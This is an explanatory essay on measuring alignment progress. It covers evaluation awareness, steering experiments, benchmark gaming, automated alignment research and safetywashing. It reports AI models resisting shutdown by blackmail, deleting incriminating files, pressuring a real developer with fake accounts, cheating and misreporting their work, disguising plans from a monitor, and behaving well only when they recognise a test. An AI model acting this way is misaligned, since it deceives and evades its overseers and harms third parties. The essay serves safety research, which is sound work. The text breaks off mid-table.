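# Which alignment advances count as safety progress, and how their impact is measured

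## What has to be shown before an alignment result counts as safety progress

AI alignment is the branch of AI research aimed at getting systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. It concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). For example, a chatbot has a capability problem if it cannot do long division, but an alignment problem if it can and gives a wrong answer to please the user. Researchers work mostly on behaviour because they can observe it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also emphasises behaviour in its definition of alignment.

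*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. By these definitions, safety progress is a reduction in the probability or severity of harm from AI. Alignment papers usually report a better score on a test, and it takes a good deal of argument to show that the better score reflects such a reduction.

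Much of the work on alignment is behavioural fine-tuning, which means training a base model further to change how it acts. Companies make the base model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including unpleasant ones. In the best-known version of behavioural fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other versions use written principles or example conversations. People have long disputed how much RLHF should count as safety progress.

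Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does. Researchers record the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, look for patterns that correlate with a concept, and alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. Steering is a form of alteration in which they add or subtract a direction in the internal activity.

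### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has a model that sometimes deceives its users. The staff write 1,000 test questions for which they have independent evidence that the model knows the truth, and the model answers 200 of them deceptively. They add training data, mostly conversations in which an assistant admits awkward facts, and train again. The new model answers 50 of the questions deceptively, which lowers the rate from 20% to 5%.

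Luck is not a likely explanation. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, and the fall is 15. But a statistically solid fall leaves most of the interesting questions open:

- Does the score reflect how the model behaves outside the test?
- Is the new model merely more capable? If the old one lied mainly to cover up tasks it had failed, a model that fails less has less to cover up.
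- Did the new data cause the fall, or did something else that changed between the two versions?
- Would the fall have come anyway, from the next routine update or from a method that a rival had already published?
- Does any of this bear on severe harm?

### Behaviour improved, this technique improved it, risk fell

An announcement of the result would probably combine the claims that the model's behaviour improved, that the new data caused the improvement, and that risk fell. But the behaviour could have improved for another reason, and even if the new data did improve it, risk may not have fallen.

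A better test score does not by itself show that a model behaves better outside the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction corresponding to this awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. That figure cannot simply be taken as the true rate either. Google DeepMind concede that in such experiments it is hard to show that an intervention removed the awareness without disturbing the model in some other way. Still, the result is a reason to be less confident in the laboratory's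 5%, since some of the drop in deception may occur only during the test.

Suppose the improvement is real and records of ordinary use confirm it, but the laboratory also switched to a newer base model in the same month. When it retrains the newer model without the honesty data, the rate is 6%, so the data accounts for only one point of the fifteen-point improvement. This kind of experiment, which removes one component to see how much the result depends on it, is called an ablation.

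Or suppose that the ablation favours the data: without it, the rate stays at 20%. The technique worked. Risk may hardly have moved, and a little arithmetic shows why. On the simplest reading of risk, one multiplies the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Suppose three quarters of the old model's deceptive answers were face-saving fibs, such as claiming to have double-checked a sum, and the rest concealed security holes in code. If a fib has a severity of 1 and a concealed hole 1,000, the old model's risk per question is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.15. If the new data removed all the fibs and none of the concealment, the risk is now 50. Deceptive answers fell by 75%, but risk fell by only about 0.3%. These severities are made up, but they are consistent with the headline rate.

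A technique can also work without reducing risk. A laboratory that trusts its new model may give it more to do. If the deception rate falls by a factor of four but the number of consequential tasks rises tenfold, the total number of deceptions increases. And if the laboratory would have adopted an equally good method within a few weeks anyway, the work's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is a few weeks of somewhat better behaviour.

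*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a temptation much like those in the test. This lowered the misalignment rate, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime), only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

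The researchers then tried a dataset that looked much less like the test, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the result of a test-like dataset 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. When the researchers skipped the preparation step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

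That is decent evidence that behaviour improved, on more than one measure, and good evidence that a particular step in preparing the data caused much of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious about risk. They write that models are not yet capable enough for a failing like blackmail to be catastrophic, and that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

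### An outcome that nobody can test for

Alignment studies can hardly test directly for the outcome of most concern, which is a powerful model doing serious harm. A car maker can crash a car into a wall to see how safe it is. The equivalent test here would be to give a powerful model the means to do serious harm and watch whether it does any. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) rules this out because a model that failed the test would cause real harm.

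The same researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out that this makes alignment hard to improve by trial and error. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating, but they can't safely observe what matters most for alignment, whether the model misbehaves when misbehaviour would be disastrous. Most sciences correct their mistakes because later failures expose them. In alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system, and the failure that exposed the mistake might be a catastrophe.

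Experience with weaker models helps, but only to a limited extent. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models are often easy to catch because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive clumsily, and methods that work on them may not work on models that do neither. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, a clean record so far is weak evidence about which scenario is real.

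For some harms, a laboratory can and should compare its test with what happens in the world. People already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and chatbots have encouraged vulnerable users in harmful beliefs. Casper and Mindermann treat both as things to monitor and count. This comparison is ruled out only for harms so severe that it would be unacceptable to let them happen in order to collect data.

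For those, researchers have to argue from something they can measure. Their argument is called a theory of impact, and it consists of the steps by which a piece of research is supposed to reduce harm. For the invented laboratory, the steps might be that the new data reduces deception on the test, that it therefore reduces deception in ordinary use, that the same kind of data will work on a much stronger successor, and that a successor that answers honestly will let its overseers discover dangerous plans in time. Any of these steps can fail, and if each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 24% chance of holding.

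When researchers cannot test a goal directly, they can measure progress on a proxy task, a task on today's models that stands in for the goal. In an example from Google DeepMind, the distant goal is to be able to tell how aligned future models are, and a nearer goal is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them. The proxy task is to take a current model whose behaviour changes under test and try to suppress the change. Google DeepMind judges a proxy by whether success at it would make you believe you had made progress on the goal. It also warns against optimising too hard for the proxy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" will score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. There is no agreed standard for deciding which proxies are good. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025)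 contrasts this lack with the trusted metrics of other machine-learning fields.

A result on a proxy task also needs a baseline for comparison. The weakest baseline is the untreated model, which here deceives 20% of the time. A more demanding one is the simplest existing method. If adding one line of instructions that asks the untreated model not to mislead anyone lowers the rate to 7%, the training data still works, but its advantage over the instruction is two points. The laboratory would then have to show that those two points matter or that the instruction fails somewhere the training does not.

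### Changing a model and informing people about it

The example so far has concerned a technique that alters the model, but much alignment research does not alter anything. In 2023, Anthropic divided its aims into developing better techniques for making AI systems safer and finding better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are. Ji and colleagues similarly distinguish "forward alignment", which trains systems to be aligned, from "backward alignment", which gathers evidence about whether they are and governs them accordingly. They class interpretability as backward alignment. The terms are still used, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls that limit harm even from an imperfectly aligned system.

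Fine-tuning has the more direct route to impact. If the change in behaviour is real and carries over to the situations that matter, the model does less harm even if nobody understands why.

A finding about a model reduces risk only if it is correct, reaches somebody with the authority to act, and leads that person to do something they would not otherwise have done. Suppose an interpretability team concludes that its laboratory's new model would deceive 18% of the time if it did not recognise the test. The laboratory can then delay the release, keep the model away from sensitive work, or go back to the training data. If it releases the model as planned, with the same permissions, the finding has not reduced the risk. A study that wrongly finds the model safe is worse than no study, since it may persuade the laboratory to drop a precaution.

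This makes the two kinds of work hard to compare. Fine-tuning researchers can report how often a behaviour occurs before and after training, but even fully successful interpretability work may leave every behavioural score unchanged or make the model look worse, as happened with Sonnet 4.5. Ranking research by improvement in test scores therefore has a built-in bias towards fine-tuning. The relative value of the two also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic expected its training techniques to matter most if alignment is quite tractable, and its work on understanding and evaluation to matter more as the problem gets harder. If alignment is close to impossible, that work would supply the case for halting development.

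The line is not perfectly sharp. Steering changed Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, but it was used to find out how the model would behave, so in that use it belongs with the methods that inform. Information also feeds back into training. An alignment assessment that Anthropic ran while training Claude 4 revealed the blackmail problem, which led to the new training data.

Training can also make a test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of their test lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on held-out measures. They call such training risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Anthropic used such data for Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without such data. The two models differ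 in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that the data caused the difference. If the invented laboratory's new conversations closely resemble its 1,000 questions, it has the same problem, and it will need new questions, unlike anything in the training data, before it can say how honest the model is elsewhere.

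## Whether a better test score means better behaviour

A model can do well on an alignment test because it recognises the test, or because its training happened to suit that test's quirks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented case of recognition affecting a score. How much can be concluded from its 0% and roughly 8% results depends on the details of the experiment.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the hundred honeypots

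Both figures come from 100 prompts that Anthropic calls synthetic honeypots. A honeypot gives a model a chance to misbehave and some reason to think nobody will notice. In one, the model plays an AI assistant that has been leaking a company's proprietary techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

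According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action on about 11% of these prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 took none. (Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% on prompts of this kind.) But on more than 80% of the prompts, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

A model can recognise a test without remarking on it. To look for this, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models. A language model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score, called a logit, and one can push the new model's logits further in the direction in which they already differ from the old model's:

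$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}})$$

At α = 0 this is Sonnet 4.5 itself, and at α = 1 it exaggerates whatever changed since Sonnet 4. The exaggerated version said more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. In one example it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 did not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had some of the relevant information but didn't state it. These results don't show that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Testing that required reducing the awareness and observing what the model did.

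### How they made the direction

They tried fourteen directions in the model's internal activity. Four came from contrastive pairs, which are very simple to make. One writes two short texts that differ in the concept of interest, runs the model on each, records its internal activity *h* at the final token (a word or piece of a word), and subtracts:

$$v = h(x^{+}) - h(x^{-}), \qquad h' = h - c\,v$$

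The first equation produces the direction *v*. The second is the intervention, which subtracts *v* at every token the model processes, with *c* setting the strength. In one pair, $x^{+}$ was "The following is a fictional scenario" and $x^{-}$ replaced "fictional" with "real". Another pair contrasted an assistant being tested through a simulated conversation with one simply having a conversation.

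The other ten directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Four of the ten had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of Sonnet 4.5's training, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The team chose the other six in a more ad hoc way, including one labelled "Living in a simulation or dream".

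Subtracting any of the fourteen directions made the model remark on tests significantly less often, but the effect on its behaviour varied more. Most directions produced misaligned actions on 1–5% of the prompts or on none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. People quote the highest rate, which is biased upwards because it was chosen from fourteen noisy results. With 100 prompts, a rate of 8% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Averaging the fourteen wouldn't give the right answer either, because a direction that had little effect may have left much of the model's awareness of being tested in place.

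Google DeepMind reports that the best of these directions came from a single contrastive pair, which the SAE features did not beat despite the field's years of work on them. Anthropic's own text is less decisive. In a second experiment, in which an auditing model held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5, it singles out one direction of each type for raising several kinds of bad behaviour: the "Fake or suspicious content" feature and the fictional-versus-real pair. The comparison was also not quite fair, because the researchers scaled the SAE directions to a common length but left the contrastive ones at their original, varying lengths, so some directions steered the model more strongly than others.

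Still, a contrastive pair of sentences could plausibly match an SAE here, even though the SAE is a large trained network, because the pair starts from the distinction the researchers care about. An SAE learns whatever features help it reconstruct the model's activity, and none of them has to correspond to "I am being tested". The nearest available features concerned fantasy, fiction and fakery. Google DeepMind similarly concludes that SAEs are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once the target is known. It also asks whether the best-performing direction represents awareness of tests or only awareness of fiction.

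### Ruling out side effects

Anthropic's main check that steering had not simply damaged the model was to subtract ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the others. The model then took no misaligned actions, and its remarks about tests declined less. This is good evidence against the damage explanation for the SAE directions, but weaker evidence for the contrastive directions, because the random features did not match their lengths. The researchers also used a classifier to discard garbled responses, though they set the steering strength by trial and error and say the field needs more systematic methods.

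The direction may also encode something besides awareness. If it partly encoded ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if awareness of being tested had no effect. Anthropic cannot rule this out, but points out that the contrastive sentences don't mention good or bad conduct and that the SAE features do not seem to be about ethics.

The team also looked for the effect in a model without steering. They drew ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version mentioned being tested too often. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the awareness features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. The direction of the effect fits the awareness explanation, but the effect accounts for only a small part of the variation.

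In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave on such prompts usually do reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have somewhat degraded its reasoning.

A cleaner check would use a model if researchers already know how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Hua, who has worked on the same problem, has trained model organisms (models deliberately given a known flaw) that act differently under evaluation. If steering such a model during a test brings out the behaviour it was trained to show in ordinary use, the steering has probably removed its awareness of being tested and not just damaged the model.

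### How much of the improvement was real

On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test every time and never sabotaged the research. When steered to suppress its recognition of tests, it did so in one or a few cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test only 10% of the time and behaved well with or without steering. Steering raised the misalignment rate of an earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot by more than the final model's, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate, so the last part of training seems to have improved the model in ways that do not depend on recognising a test.

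So the answer depends on the test. On the honeypots, a fall from 11% to 0% may really be a fall from 11% to 8% or 9%. On the sabotage prompts, nearly all of a much larger fall remains after accounting for the model's awareness of being tested. The blogger Zvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in parts of the assessment where it had no cue that it was being tested. However, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025).

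A model that recognises a test may behave well without scheming to pass. Anthropic notes that an obviously staged temptation might just remind the model of its principles. The score could still overstate how well the model behaves in real use, because a real temptation may come without that reminder.

### Evaluation awareness at the end of 2026

Evaluators soon began losing results because of this problem. Anthropic declined to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to a system card passage quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, the model recognised the tests so often that Anthropic did not trust them to represent real emergencies. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but it saw so much awareness of being tested that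 it did not think its tests provided much evidence, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes on a discussion forum.

Models from companies other than Anthropic can also detect when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a laboratory called Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

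*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report on its tests of unreleased models, describes a wider trend in which several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. But a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it reported that the model talked about tests much more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

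For Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2, the size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its audits, and a judge then scored how much evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored above the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers would need that information to know how much to discount a good score.

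A simple way to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its score is to tell it that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less than the older one without the line and 46 points less with it, so a benchmark that a model could easily identify would have made the improvement look twice as large.

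Thinking that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right to the extent that the model's grounds for believing in a simulation are poor, since it could form the same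 belief on equally poor grounds in real use.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5. The news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from better recognition of tests. A year after Sonnet 4.5, that question was still open for then-current models.

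More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI built an environment that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, where models consider the possibility of a test much less often than under Petri, a widely used auditing tool from Anthropic. Steering is the other main remedy, but it requires access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers will need such access to keep making rigorous claims about safety.

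### When a measure becomes a target

A model can also improve its score without doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests leading models, on systems that did this by exploiting the evaluation's infrastructure or visible test cases.

Such cases fit Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. After reviewing 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban argue that the two fields share this problem. They caution that a good score beside a bad outcome is only a symptom, and that to learn what went wrong, one has to separately measure what the score was meant to track.

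A model's own account of its work can't replace that measurement. In runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its code, in ways that materially changed what its solution did. When peralice skimmed those runs, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong.

### Ten failures and the tests held back

A fix can fail to carry over beyond the tests used to develop it, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested or hide its behaviour. Researchers usually check for this by holding back some tests during development and running them at the end. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, with AI agents as the researchers.

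For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. They could see one another's results. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code for violations. The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined their score, but not the test questions. They did not know that another benchmark existed.

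| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the held-out test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | New dataset, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Unseen type of jailbreak and a different grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or a tool's output | Agent tasks that involve tools |
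| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Unseen set of games |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
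| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Game choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

The score for each benchmark *b* is what the researchers call the closed fraction:

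$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, training has closed half the gap. A negative value means the model got worse.

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* fractions. This makes it hard to do well by specialising. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of only 34%. If the third benchmark had not improved at all, the score would have been zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three scores 60%.

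On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, so the improvements carried over at least in direction. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones in two further ways. They applied them to larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains held. They also ran Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test for up to five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. The Petri result is the most convincing of these because nobody had selected methods by their Petri scores.

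The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, while the best sycophancy method in the main run closed about 26%. Benchmark gains carried over unevenly to the audits. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, which is no better given the margin of error. One of the worst methods on the leaderboard raised it to 8.1, despite having a slightly positive benchmark score. On prompt injection, too, the winner did little better than a middling method, scoring 2.1 against 2.5, compared with 8.7 for the untrained model.

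A higher score meant better behaviour up to a point, but beyond it the agents may have been optimising for the benchmark alone. Chen and colleagues leave this open because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The small models may instead have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach, or each gain in score may have improved behaviour a little less than the one before.

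Each method also had to pass a capability check on samples from three standard tests, covering college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's. With samples of 200 or 300 questions, this is a loose requirement, and a method could pass despite a drop of 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

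For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on a proposal, producing 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They found no detectable difference between 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they did not.

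A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of those runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one cheating method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about agents that try harder.

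In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result also covers only those ten failures, which researchers had already identified and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to research tasks that are harder to check. They describe all their evaluations, including Petri, as proxies for misalignment in actual use.

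### Why one benchmark was not enough

The researchers also had agents optimise for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other, meaning the model had become easier to hijack there.

They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But on three refusal benchmarks not used to develop it, each team's winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

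There are many ways to raise a test score, and most don't produce the intended improvement. A model can learn the surface form of one kind of attack. It can also learn to refuse more, and a model that refuses nearly everything scores very well on a test containing only harmful requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

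Adding benchmarks helps to the extent that they differ in ways that defeat these tricks. A method that has learned only to spot a strange string of characters fails on a benchmark that disguises the request as role-play. The best deception method applied the same idea to its training data. It used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and trained the model to correct the false statement and accept the true one. A model that had merely learned to contradict the user would have failed on half the examples.

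Another 1,000 honesty questions of the same kind would make the invented laboratory's estimate more precise but no more relevant. Chen and colleagues found that how far a fix generalised depended on which benchmark they had optimised, and that this was hard to predict. They therefore recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

### Shallow and deep changes

A fix that passes its held-out tests may still be shallow, meaning that training changed the model's outputs but left in place most of what produced the old behaviour. After a shallow fix, the old behaviour would presumably return more easily, under an unusual prompt or in later training.

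The best-known evidence that safety training is shallow concerns refusal. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped to show that a single direction in a language model's internal activity mediates refusal, and that removing it can make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The experiment shows where an intervention works, but not how deeply training changed the model. The result could mean that safety training only added a switch to a model that was still able and ready to help with anything, but a more thorough change of character might also affect the output through a single direction. Ulurmak and Kurban class the idea that safety training changes behaviour without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis, specific to particular models and interventions.

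Some evidence, however, suggests that training can improve behaviour beyond the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on conversations about other people's ethical dilemmas made it behave better in situations that looked nothing like them, which is hard to explain as a memorised response. The final Sonnet 4.5 model's good behaviour also depended less on recognising tests than an earlier snapshot's had. How deeply training changes behaviour is probably a matter of degree and varies with the training data.

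It is even less clear whether good behaviour survives further training. Even training aimed at behaviour can weaken it. In a 2024 study by Razin and colleagues, a common form of preference training on small datasets cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. One of the human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study avoids this form of training because of that result. Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another. For example, training a model to answer consistently can entrench its existing bad tendencies.

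Commercial models undergo extensive reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, which rewards results and may conflict with honesty or restraint. The obvious experiment is to apply one of the ten fixes, train the model this way, and then repeat the held-out tests and the audits. Chen and colleagues list this as untested.

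## Separating safety gains from general capability

Suppose the invented laboratory writes its new questions and the deception rate on them is still 5%. The model may have become more honest, or only more capable. Most comparisons between older and newer models have the same ambiguity, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how far general capability accounts for scores on common safety benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety advance, whether deliberately or not. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and applicants for safety funding have a reason to describe ordinary machine learning that way.

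### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts with a table *B*, which has a row for each language model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the first principal component, which is the set of weights *w* that spreads the models out most when one adds up their weighted scores. That sum is the model's capability score:

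$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot w)_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

The component gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish the models, whereas a plain average would weight every benchmark equally. It captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, so one number describes these models fairly well. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

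The second step takes a safety benchmark, turns it round if necessary so that a higher score means safer, and computes its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and none of the *n* models tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Take five models, with 1 as the lowest rank:

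| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety benchmark Y | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

On X, only the top two models change places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On Y, the squared rank differences add up to 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

A developer could probably raise its score on benchmark X by training a bigger model, so a high score is poor evidence of any special work on safety. That doesn't make X worthless or show that capability causes the safety, since something else may raise both. Stronger models do no better on Y, but this isn't evidence that Y measures safety, because random scores would also tend to have a correlation with capability near zero. Five models are also a very small sample. If the safety ranks are shuffled at random, 41 of the 120 possible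 orders give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, though only 5 give 0.9 or higher.

### What Ren and colleagues found in 2024

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. These are results for chat models:

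| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
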